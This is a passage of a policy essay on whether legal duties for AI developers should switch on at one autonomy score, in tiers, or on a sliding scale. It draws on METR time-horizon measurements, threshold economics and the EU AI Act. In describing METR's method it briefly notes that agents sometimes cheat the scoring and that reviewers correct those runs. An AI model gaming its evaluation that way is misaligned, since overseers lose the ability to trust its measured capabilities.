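# Single thresholds, tiers and sliding scales for legal duties tied to measured AI autonomy

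## What it means to tie legal duties to measured autonomy

Governments often tie legal duties to something they can count. For example, a company whose turnover passes a certain figure must publish fuller accounts. For artificial intelligence, legislators have so far mostly used the amount of computing power that goes into training a model. They could also use autonomy, meaning how much a system can do without human help. A developer would put its system through a standard test, and the score would determine the developer's duties. Legislators would have to choose whether the duties all apply at one score, are added in stages at several scores, or increase gradually as the score rises.

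Suppose two companies test their AI agents on the same set of tasks. (An agent is, loosely, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses software tools along the way, though researchers have no standard definition, as Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents*.) Each agent's score is the length of job it finishes half the time, measured by how long the job takes a skilled person. One agent scores 7.9 hours and the other 8.1. If the legal threshold is 8 hours, the second company must hire an auditor, report incidents to a regulator and write a safety plan, while the first has none of these duties.

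The audit alone takes substantial work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe it as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with access to non-public material including model internals, training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. In the example, twelve minutes determine whether the developer must undergo this audit.

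### Cliff, tiers and sliding scale

The trigger of a duty is the measured quantity, together with the value of it, that brings the duty into force. Here the trigger is a score of 8 hours. It helps to draw each design as a graph, with the agent's score along the bottom and the developer's burden up the side. Say that the full set of duties costs $6 million a year. (All the money figures in this part are invented.)

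In a cliff design, all the duties start at one value of the trigger. On the graph, the burden is zero up to 8 hours, then jumps to $6 million and stays there. An agent at 8.1 hours brings the same burden as one at 80 hours.

A tiered rule has several thresholds, each of which adds some of the duties. For example, incident reporting could start at 2 hours and cost $1 million, the safety plan at 4 hours and add $2 million, and the audit at 8 hours and add $3 million. The line then rises in three unequal steps to the same $6 million.

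In a sliding scale, the amount of a duty rises continuously with the trigger. For example, the burden might start at zero at 4 hours and grow by $1 million for each further hour until it reaches $6 million at 10 hours. This works only for duties that come in amounts, such as audits, which Brundage and colleagues sort into four levels of assurance. The higher the level, the less the auditors take on trust from the company. A sliding scale wouldn't work for a duty to register with a regulator, since a firm has either registered or it hasn't.

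| Design | Burden at 7.9 hours | Burden at 8.1 hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | $0 | $6 million | $6 million |
| Tiers | $3 million | $6 million | $3 million |
| Sliding scale | $3.9 million | $4.1 million | $0.2 million |

The smaller differences in the lower rows have a price, which is that the developer of the 7.9-hour agent now pays something too.

Tax economists use the term "notch" for a point where a small change in behaviour causes a jump in the total burden. The cliff has a notch at 8 hours. A developer that expects $1 million more profit from the 8.1-hour agent than from the 7.9-hour one ends up $5 million worse off if it releases the better agent. Each step of the staircase is also a notch, but a smaller one.

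A kink is a point where the burden starts growing at a different rate but the total does not jump. The sliding scale has a kink at 4 hours, where the developer's cost for an extra hour rises from nothing to $1 million. At 4.1 hours the developer owes just $100,000, so an improvement that adds $1 million in profit is still worth making.

Bunching is an unusual concentration of firms or products just on the favourable side of a threshold. Suppose that without any law ten agents would score between 7.5 and 8 hours, ten between 8 and 8.5, and ten between 8.5 and 9. With a law whose duties all begin at 8 hours, a regulator instead counts 22, 1 and 7. There are twelve more agents than expected just below the threshold and twelve fewer above it. The counts alone don't show why. Developers may have built weaker agents, or they may have built the same agents and put less effort into testing them.

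### The tested score

"Autonomy" has two meanings in this debate, and a law could use either. One is a score from tests of how much a system can do without human help, which is what "measured autonomy" means from here on. The other is a category for how much control a system leaves to its user.

The best-known autonomy score based on testing comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to do it, that a system completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security specialists to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates. The AI agent then attempts each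 task six times. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, which describes the same method, gives about eight.) Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the probability of success for each length of task.

One can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, b is a number for how steeply success falls off, and h is the 50% horizon. At t = h the bracket equals 2 and p is one half. To find the 80% horizon, put p = 0.8 and solve for t, which gives t = h / 4^(1/b). If b is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of only 2 hours. A law that put its trigger at "8 hours" without a success rate would leave the trigger undefined by a factor of four.

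According to METR, a time horizon measures how hard a task an agent can finish, not how long the agent can run by itself. An agent with a 2-hour horizon also does not necessarily have an even chance of finishing each 2-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

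The horizon has grown so fast that METR has had trouble keeping up. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set of tasks, and that change alone raised the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March, so even the second figure is provisional. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview but gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's 80% horizon at about 4 hours.

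METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has a full title that ends with "and are getting harder to measure". The update added tasks that were far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. One task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a legislator had written METR's score into a statute in the spring of 2026, the test behind it would have changed by the winter.

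For a legal trigger, the growth rate of measured autonomy matters as much as its level. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon doubles every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with 165 days on the old. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon of leading agents grows from 7.9 to 8.1 hours in under five days, and from 1 hour to 8 hours, three doublings, in about thirteen months. A legislature can easily take that long to pass a bill, so leading systems may already have crossed a threshold by the time the duties begin, even if it seemed far off at the bill's first reading.

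Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for an AI. METR's curve is based on the assumption that difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a human needs, so that each doubling counts the same. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, recomputed the scores from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. The move from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than the move from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This matters most for the sliding scale, because its designer has to decide what counts as an equal step along the horizontal axis.

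The test may also differ from real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, have success criteria that a computer can check, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Naam compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of agents. At 80% success, agents inside Google managed tasks of about 9 minutes and agents inside OpenAI about 16 minutes after his adjustment for faulty or ambiguous tasks. The projections were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of that gap arises because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the task. Naam grants that a specialist may be up to ten times faster, but that would not explain the whole gap.

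Legislators would have to specify the tasks behind an autonomy threshold as carefully as the number. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success in October varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If an 8-hour trigger referred to tasks like these, OpenAI's agents would still be under it, whereas Mythos Preview had passed 8 hours on METR's tasks months earlier.

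### The level of user control

Academic definitions of autonomy tend to focus on the absence of a supervisor. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) narrows this to the ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. Autonomy levels sort systems by that standard, usually on the model of the six-level scale for driving automation, where the human driver does everything at level 0.

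An AI agent's level of autonomy can depend on a single setting. Cihon and colleagues examined AutoGen, a free software framework for building agents, in which each application's developer chooses when the agent must consult a person. The agent seeks human input after every step if the setting is "always", and runs without waiting for a person once it has started if the setting is "never".

The setting does not depend on how capable the underlying model is, so a model can be high on one kind of autonomy and low on the other. A model with a 10-hour horizon that must ask permission at every step has a high tested score and a low autonomy level. The autonomy level is high and the tested score low when a model that can barely manage 20-minute tasks works on a company's files with the setting at "never".

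A maker normally declares its product's level of autonomy itself, but outsiders can check it to some extent. Cihon and colleagues had three people read the source code of ten AutoGen applications and rate each on five attributes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the raters' agreement was 0.65 on how the application keeps humans involved but only 0.30 on what actions it can take. Some questions had no clear answer even with access to the code. Cihon and colleagues ask, for example, whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval for each mouse click.

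A law might use the tested score because it describes what the system could do without supervision and does not depend on which customer uses the model or how they configure it. That suits duties that fall on the developer before release, such as an audit or a safety plan. Testing adds cost and delay, since an evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, and running a capable agent to see what it does carries some risk.

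The autonomy level is a suitable basis for duties on whoever deploys the system, such as keeping logs or having a person approve payments. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue for gradations because an agent that runs through a fixed workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need strict checks. A regulator who treats the two alike will either burden the first unnecessarily or leave the second unsupervised. The level is easy to establish but also easy to change, since an operator who has declared a low level can alter the setting the next day.

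### What laws count today

Existing laws use triggers other than measured autonomy. The most common for advanced AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 United States executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares these two with the United Kingdom's non-statutory code and finds that all three are based only on training. They therefore miss capability gains that developers make after training by letting a system use more computation on each answer or by giving it better tools. This gap is a large part of the appeal of measuring what the finished system does.

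Revenue is another trigger. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and adds duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million. A third trigger is field of use. The EU AI Act lists uses such as hiring and credit scoring as high-risk, whatever the size of the model behind them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) also mention the number of users as a possible trigger. They call thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to include ways to replace the metric as well as update its value.

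No law in force at the end of 2026 appears to use a measured autonomy score to trigger a legal duty, and no pending bill is known to do so. This is hard to confirm because American state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone, and Ansari's comparison leaves the states out.

Several existing rules come close to tying legal duties to measured autonomy. Regulators of self-driving cars already tailor rules to autonomy levels. An annex to the AI Act lets the European Commission classify a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute. The model's level of autonomy is one of the criteria, but the annex sets no test or threshold for it. California's Act includes certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight among its catastrophic risks. Autonomy is therefore part of how the Act defines harm, but compute and revenue trigger the duties.

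The companies have gone further than the legislators. OpenAI wants a legal requirement for AI laboratories to report indicators of how far AI is speeding up its own development. This would be a duty to measure, and no score would trigger other duties. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold of roughly the kind at issue, for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who concluded in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed that threshold. Her evidence was a METR investigation inside the company, and Anthropic had redacted some of its key findings before publication.

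## The case for a single threshold

Advocates of a single threshold mostly argue for one based on training compute, since legislators already use that trigger. They point out that a single threshold is cheap for a regulator to apply and that a firm can work out in advance whether it will be above or below it. Most firms fall below the threshold and have no duties under it. Only some of these advantages carry over to a threshold based on a tested autonomy score.

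### A first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They propose the threshold as a first filter. A developer above it would notify the regulator, test its model and assess the risks, and the results would determine which safety measures it must take. They accept that some precautionary measures could also start at the threshold, as long as the regulator can lift them if they prove unnecessary. The increase in duties at the threshold would therefore be fairly small, consisting mainly of duties to investigate and report.

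Supporters of a single threshold prefer to base it on compute because compute correlates with ability and is easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the company renting out the chips can confirm it without seeing the model. Evading the threshold is also hard, because a developer that trains with less compute generally gets a weaker model. And because compute is expensive, small firms fall below the threshold without a special exemption.

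An autonomy score lacks several of these advantages, partly because it doesn't exist until there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler regard tests of ability as a better guide to risk than compute, but in 2024 they thought such tests were too difficult, and came too late in a model's development, to serve as a first filter. They would use compute to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what happens next. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo's (2025) comments on a draft of the California report, recommends the same pairing. An autonomy threshold would then apply only to developers past the compute threshold, and only they would have to pay for the autonomy test.

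Arnold and Bernardo, who work on law and AI, say a threshold should be a "clear, measurable, and verifiable bar" that correlates with the risk. They admit that any number is somewhat arbitrary because most characteristics are continuous, but governments still set speed limits at 65 miles per hour rather than 66. The comparison answers the complaint that the number is arbitrary. It doesn't quite answer the complaint about the jump in duties at the line, because a driver at 66 risks a small fine at most, while a developer just over the threshold owes the full $6 million a year.

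Supporters of a compute threshold also argue that it gives firms certainty about whether the duties apply, since firms' compute use typically differs by orders of magnitude. A company planning a training run a tenth the size of the threshold knows it is out of scope. Autonomy scores give less warning because they climb quickly and a developer can only guess its next model's score until training is finished.

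### Why a fixed cost can justify a jump

The economic argument for a jump in duties starts from the cost of compliance, much of which is the same however risky the system is. An auditor has to learn how the company works before checking anything, and a safety plan for a weak agent needs nearly as many meetings as one for a strong agent. But the benefit of the duties grows with the risk.

Let x be the agent's time horizon in hours, F the fixed cost of the duties, c any further cost per hour of horizon, and b the harm that the duties prevent per hour of horizon. The duties are worth imposing when

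b·x > F + c·x, which means x > F / (b − c)

as long as b is greater than c. Suppose that F is $6 million a year, c is zero and the duties prevent $750,000 of harm a year for each hour of horizon. The best threshold is then 8 hours. Below it, the duties cost more than they achieve. Above it they are worth having, and since nobody can buy part of a fixed cost, the developer's burden has to jump from nothing to $6 million. A sliding scale that charges $100,000 at 4.1 hours assumes that there is a useful audit for $100,000.

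The legal scholar C. Stephen Bradford made this case for small-business exemptions in 2004. AcaWiki's *Does Size Matter*, a summary of his article, reports that he found lasting economies of scale in compliance, and that exemptions are efficient when there are fixed costs, even if costs and benefits don't grow linearly. It reports the same result for tiers. The formula gives a threshold for each duty, not for the whole package, so if incident reporting costs little to set up and an audit costs a lot, their best thresholds will differ. The argument supports one common threshold only where the duties share their fixed costs, for example because the same compliance team handles them all.

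Measuring who is above the line also costs money. *Optimal coverage of an emission tax*, by De Cara, Henry and Jayet, works out where to exempt small emitters when the state has to monitor and verify every emitter it taxes. A broader tax cuts emissions more cheaply but costs more to monitor, and the best cut-off balances the two. The paper defines the cut-off by some characteristic of the firm. An autonomy threshold makes this harder because a developer may have to pay for the whole test just to show that it is exempt, which is another reason to put a cheap filter before the full test.

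The formula has a weakness near the threshold it sets, because it doesn't account for how the developer will react. At 8.1 hours, the duties cost $6 million and prevent about $6,075,000 of harm, so society gains only about $75,000. The developer can save $6 million by getting back under 8 hours, which is 80 times what society gains from the duties.

### What happens when firms react

*Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) also models how firms respond to the threshold. Firms differ in efficiency and choose how much to produce, and each unit of output harms outsiders. Regulation reduces the harm per unit but doesn't eliminate it, and it costs each regulated firm a fixed sum plus an amount per unit. Firms that produce no more than a set limit are exempt. The most efficient firms produce well above the limit and comply. The least efficient would have stayed below it anyway. Those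 in the middle produce exactly the limit, and some of them cut their output sharply to do so.

Economists usually count that clustering as waste, but Kaplow shows that it can do good. Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units that each cause $1 of harm, while unregulated units cause $3 each. If the firm drops to an exempt limit of 30 units, total harm falls from $100 to $90. With the limit at 50 units, harm would rise to $150. In general, the move down helps when

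(harm per unregulated unit × the limit) < (harm per regulated unit × the firm's regulated output).

This condition includes only the change in harm to others. The compliance cost cancels out because a firm on the margin is indifferent between the two options, so what it saves on compliance equals the profit it gives up by producing less.

So higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a higher exemption, contrary to the simple formula. The best exemption can be zero however expensive compliance is. An exemption lets in firms that couldn't afford to operate under the rules, and if unregulated output is harmful enough, those firms do more damage than their output is worth. At the other extreme, it can be best to set a limit that every firm chooses to stay under, so that no firm is regulated and all of the benefit comes from large firms staying smaller than they otherwise would.

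An autonomy cliff could work in the same way if developers responded by building weaker agents. A developer that stops at 7.9 hours when it could have reached 12 has reduced the risk, even though it was never audited. The law would then act as a soft cap on autonomy. However, Kaplow assumes that the government observes output accurately. A developer might instead lower its agent's measured score without lowering the risk, which is called shading. In the example, this is like a firm reporting 30 units while making 100 without the safeguards, which raises harm from $100 to $300. The case for a single threshold therefore depends heavily on how hard the score is to fake. Researchers have found bunching at thresholds in other fields, but it only sometimes shows which of these responses firms chose.

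### When a notch beats a smooth incentive

*Notches* (Blinder and Rosen, 1984) argues that economists' usual dislike of notches is sometimes a mistake. Its main example is a subsidy for charitable giving. A smooth subsidy pays donors a share of everything they give, including what they would have given anyway. A notch subsidy pays a fixed grant to anyone who gives at least a certain amount. People who would never give that much ignore it, and generous people collect the grant and give as much as before. Only those in between change how much they give, some of them by a lot.

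Blinder and Rosen simulated 499 people with equal incomes and different tastes for giving. Without a subsidy, they gave 24.3 units in total, where one unit is one person's income. A smooth 20% subsidy raised the total to 30.5. Blinder and Rosen then looked for notch subsidies that produced the same total. In the table below, "distortion" is the value lost because the subsidy changes people's choices, compared with giving them the same money without conditions. The last two columns add 20 or 40 cents per dollar of public money for the economic damage done by raising taxes.

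| Subsidy | Public cost | Distortion | Total cost at 20 cents | Total cost at 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, 20% | 6.1 | 0.62 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| Notch at 3% of income | 81.9 | 1.04 | 17.4 | 33.8 |
| Notch at 11.6% of income | 2.6 | 1.19 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Notch at 18.3% of income | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

A well-placed notch beats the smooth subsidy, but a badly placed one can do much worse. The notch at 3% costs the treasury thirteen times as much as the smooth subsidy, because drawing in nearly everybody takes a very large grant. The advantage also depends on how readily people switch between giving and other spending. When Blinder and Rosen assumed people were less willing to switch, the best notch beat the smooth subsidy by about 17% at the 20-cent rate, but it lost narrowly when they assumed people were more willing.

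This is only weak support for an autonomy cliff. The notch came out ahead because it saves public money, and a duty to commission an audit doesn't use public money. On distortion alone, the notch did worse than the smooth subsidy in all of these comparisons. A cliff does offer a partly equivalent saving, since a sliding scale puts paperwork on many developers whose conduct it won't change, and a cliff spares those below it.

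It also matters whether a notch rewards or penalises crossing the line. Blinder and Rosen's charity grant rewards people for reaching a level that the government wants them to reach. They condemn as a "perverse notch" the American welfare rules that withdrew a family's benefits when its income crossed a line, because those rules discouraged people from working. A cliff at an autonomy threshold also penalises crossing it, which makes sense only if legislators want developers to stay below it. A fixed reward for safety, such as fewer inspections for any developer that passes the most demanding level of audit, would be closer to the charity grant.

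### If danger jumps

Another argument for a single threshold is that risk may rise sharply at a particular level of ability. If agents are nearly harmless below that level and dangerous above it, legal duties should also increase sharply there. A sliding scale would then burden harmless agents and under-regulate dangerous ones.

AI abilities sometimes seem to arrive suddenly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute the jump to the way the test is scored. A test that gives credit only for exactly right answers can make steady improvement look sudden.

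Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 20 steps and an agent gets each one right with the same probability. As that probability rises from 0.90 to 0.94 to 0.98, the chance of completing the whole attack rises from 12% to 29% to 67%. Progress therefore looks slow when measured by single steps and fast when measured by completed attacks. The article's answer to the sceptics is that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters. For example, people care how often a self-driving car crashes, not how close it came to steering correctly. That seems right for autonomous agents too, since a company suffers much less from a break-in that fails at step 19. But even here the risk rises steeply rather than jumping at a single point.

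The argument's harder problem is where to put the threshold. According to the same article, jumps have appeared at different amounts of compute for different models and tasks. If a dozen dangerous abilities each appear at a different time horizon, the total danger rises in a dozen steps, which looks more like a case for tiers. A time horizon also summarizes performance on many different tasks, so two agents that both score 8 hours can differ in the skill that worries the regulator. A jump in danger justifies a jump in duties at a particular test score only if the score predicts the jump in danger, and nobody has shown this for any autonomy score.

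### Setting the line early

Legislators who think risk jumps at some level of autonomy but don't know which can set the legal line below the level that worries them, leaving a safety margin. How wide the margin should be depends on how harmful it would be to set the line too high or too low.

Suppose the duties cost $6 million a year and prevent $60 million of expected harm a year if an agent is past the dangerous point. They are then worth imposing once there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent is past it. If legislators think the dangerous point is equally likely to be anywhere between 4 and 16 hours, that chance reaches one in ten at 5.2 hours. Their best guess for the dangerous point is the middle of the range, 10 hours, so the margin is 4.8 hours.

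The margin costs developers the full $6 million a year for every agent between 5.2 and 10 hours, and if the dangerous point is at 10 hours, the duties on those agents achieve nothing. At METR's estimated growth rate, a frontier developer's agents would cross that gap in about four months, at a cost of about $2 million, but a smaller company that sells a 7-hour agent for years would pay every year. Heim and Koessler describe the same trade-off for compute, where a low threshold catches too many models and a high one misses some that matter. They suggest that regulators should be able to lift precautionary measures, which would make the margin cheaper because the 7-hour company could ask for relief once it was clear that its agent was safe.

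A margin also makes bunching less dangerous. Developers who want to avoid the duties will gather just under 5.2 hours instead of just under 10, and an agent whose score someone has understated as 5.1 hours instead of 6 is still well below the dangerous level. But a lower threshold covers more firms, which weakens the main argument for a single threshold, that it leaves most firms alone.

### Article 51 of the AI Act

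The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known single threshold for advanced AI, and its drafters made the increase in duties at that threshold less abrupt in several ways. Providers of all general-purpose models have some duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, sets the criteria for classifying a model as having systemic risk.

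Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and passing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it does. To challenge the presumption, the provider must show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

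The duties can also apply to a model below the threshold if the European Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include autonomy. Providers can also contest a designation, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes. The Commission can change the thresholds through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that is quicker than amending the Act.

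Suppose that the full duties cost $6 million a year. A provider just below the threshold thinks there is a 20% chance that the Commission will designate its model anyway, so its expected burden is $1.2 million. A provider just above the threshold thinks it has a 30% chance of rebutting the presumption, and the attempt would cost $500,000, so its expected burden is $4.7 million. These provisions therefore reduce the jump at the threshold from $6 million to $3.5 million. They also weaken the argument from certainty, because neither provider knows for sure what it owes.

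The Act keeps some of the advance warning that Heim and Koessler value. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or being expected to. The provider may have to do this at the planning stage, since developers allocate compute before training. A law based on an autonomy score couldn't require the same notice, because developers don't set a model's time horizon before training, as they do its compute.

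The threshold has mattered more since August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### The dispute over 10^25

Legislators chose the 10^25 figure in 2023. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, which would make the largest runs about 32 times bigger after two and a half years. By then, a threshold that once covered a few exceptional models would cover many ordinary ones.

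France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

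By April 2026 it still hadn't committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. In July the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that the duties on general-purpose models continued to apply. As of late 2026, no change to the 10^25 figure is known.

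The delay is partly political, but it is also unclear whether the line should move up or down. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But there are also reasons to raise it, since cheaper compute brings smaller firms into scope and experience may show that models just above the line are fairly harmless.

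An autonomy threshold would avoid part of this. An 8-hour agent can do much the same work in 2028 as in 2026, however its developer trained it, so the threshold would keep its meaning for longer. Arnold and Bernardo similarly describe compute as less naturally adaptable than measures of capability. But developers would cross an autonomy threshold even faster than a compute threshold. At METR's rate, the time horizon of leading agents grows about 125-fold in two and a half years, compared with 32-fold for compute. Soon nearly every serious developer would be above 8 hours, and legislators would have to decide whether the law was working as intended or the threshold should move.

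Arnold and Bernardo call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. They note that the final draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, had no mechanism for it beyond an adjustment for inflation. They recommend scheduled reviews by a competent body, within limits set by the statute. For instance, the statute could let the body extend the law only to the most advanced models in some field or to models that substantially increase a named risk. Firms would be less certain of the exact figure, but they would know when and why it could change.

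## The case for several tiers

A single threshold must serve every duty. But the fixed-cost formula gives each duty its own best threshold, and a law that used those thresholds would be tiered. Supporters of tiers argue that several small increases in duties match risk better than one large increase, and that developers can still look up in advance what each band requires.

Suppose incident reporting costs a developer $1 million a year and prevents $500,000 of harm a year for each hour of its agent's time horizon. Reporting is then worth requiring once the time horizon reaches 2 hours. A safety plan that costs $2 million a year and prevents the same harm per hour is worth requiring from 4 hours, and an audit that costs $3 million a year and prevents $375,000 per hour is worth requiring from 8 hours.

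The best single threshold for all three duties would be about 4.4 hours, where the harm they prevent, $1.375 million per hour of measured autonomy, equals their combined cost of $6 million. The law would then require no reports for a 3-hour agent, although they would prevent $1.5 million of harm and cost $1 million. It would also require an audit of a 5-hour agent, although the audit would cost $3 million and prevent less than $1.9 million of harm. Tiers avoid both mistakes, but their advantage shrinks if the duties share fixed costs.

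Smaller jumps also deter fewer improvements. A developer that expects an 8.1-hour agent to earn $4 million more than a 7.9-hour one would hold it back under a $6 million cliff. Under these tiers the step at 8 hours is $3 million, so the developer would release it.

Tiers also keep much of the certainty of a single threshold. A company planning a 6-hour agent knows that it will owe reports and a safety plan but no audit, without having to predict the agent's exact score. Tiers can include all-or-nothing duties such as registration.

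### Liability and the user's control

The best-developed proposals for tiers sort agents by autonomy level rather than by a tested score. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels to help courts decide who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. The idea comes from how the United Kingdom treats self-driving cars.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and the feature can do so safely and legally. Travelling autonomously means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it in order to step in at once. Whether a vehicle passes can depend on the place and conditions. The government's explanatory notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), give the example of a car that can drive itself only on a motorway in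 daylight.

For each feature that passes, the minister records one of two modes. A "user-in-charge" feature drives for part of a journey and needs a person who can drive the rest. While it is on, that person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, and a company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the driving and can face civil penalties. If the car demands that the person take over, the immunity ends when the time allowed runs out. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or offences caused by the person parking the car badly and walking away.

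A "no-user-in-charge" feature can drive a whole journey, as in an airport shuttle bus. A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey. Anyone who uses a driverless vehicle on the road without an authorised feature and a licensed operator commits an offence punishable by up to two years in prison.

The Act has one test and two modes, which makes three legal positions counting ordinary driving. Soder and colleagues describe it as a scheme built on levels of autonomy, but it is a precedent for only a few tiers.

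Soder and colleagues look at how broad an AI agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and how freely the agent can access outside tools. At levels 1 and 2, the agent does narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user bears most of the liability. At level 5, it decides and acts with little human intervention, and the developer bears more. "Developer" here includes everyone who builds the underlying model or the software around it. Soder and colleagues would often hold them jointly responsible, because a victim can't easily tell which of them was at fault.

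They are less clear about the middle levels. In their summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text users remain "in charge" through level 3. They expect developers to favour level 3 or 4, with features such as user approval for payments, if the law is harsher at level 5, so those are the levels where a court would most need to know who is liable.

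The legal standard could also change with the level. Under negligence, the usual rule, the victim must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. Soder and colleagues think strict liability is unlikely to suit levels 1 to 3. It might suit level 4, depending on the agent's built-in checks, and is more plausible at level 5.

Changing the liability standard from one level to the next can create a large notch. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer's agents cause $10 million of harm a year and victims can prove carelessness in a fifth of cases. The developer expects to pay $2 million a year under negligence and $10 million under strict liability. This $8 million jump is bigger than the $6 million cliff in the earlier example, so a scale with five levels can still have large steps.

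Liability also takes effect only after something has gone wrong. For duties that apply earlier, Soder and colleagues, in a brief published by the think tank Interface, suggest logs of agents' decisions, documentation of their abilities and labels that identify them. Agents with higher autonomy would also need audits and tests before release, and the most advanced might need to be registered. The brief leaves open whether a level 5 agent should need official permission for high-risk uses, as a self-driving car does in Britain.

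They see two weaknesses in the analogy with cars. First, Britain authorises a self-driving car before anyone may use it, but agents go through no such approval, so users must take more care in choosing one. Second, a rule that less control always means less liability would encourage people to set a level 5 agent loose and blame its developer for the results. They therefore want neither side to escape liability entirely. There was also no evidence from the cars themselves, because Britain had no automated vehicles on its roads in April 2025.

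### Five user roles and a certificate

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the user does. They illustrate the levels with a single agent that has the same model and tools at every level and is asked each time to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

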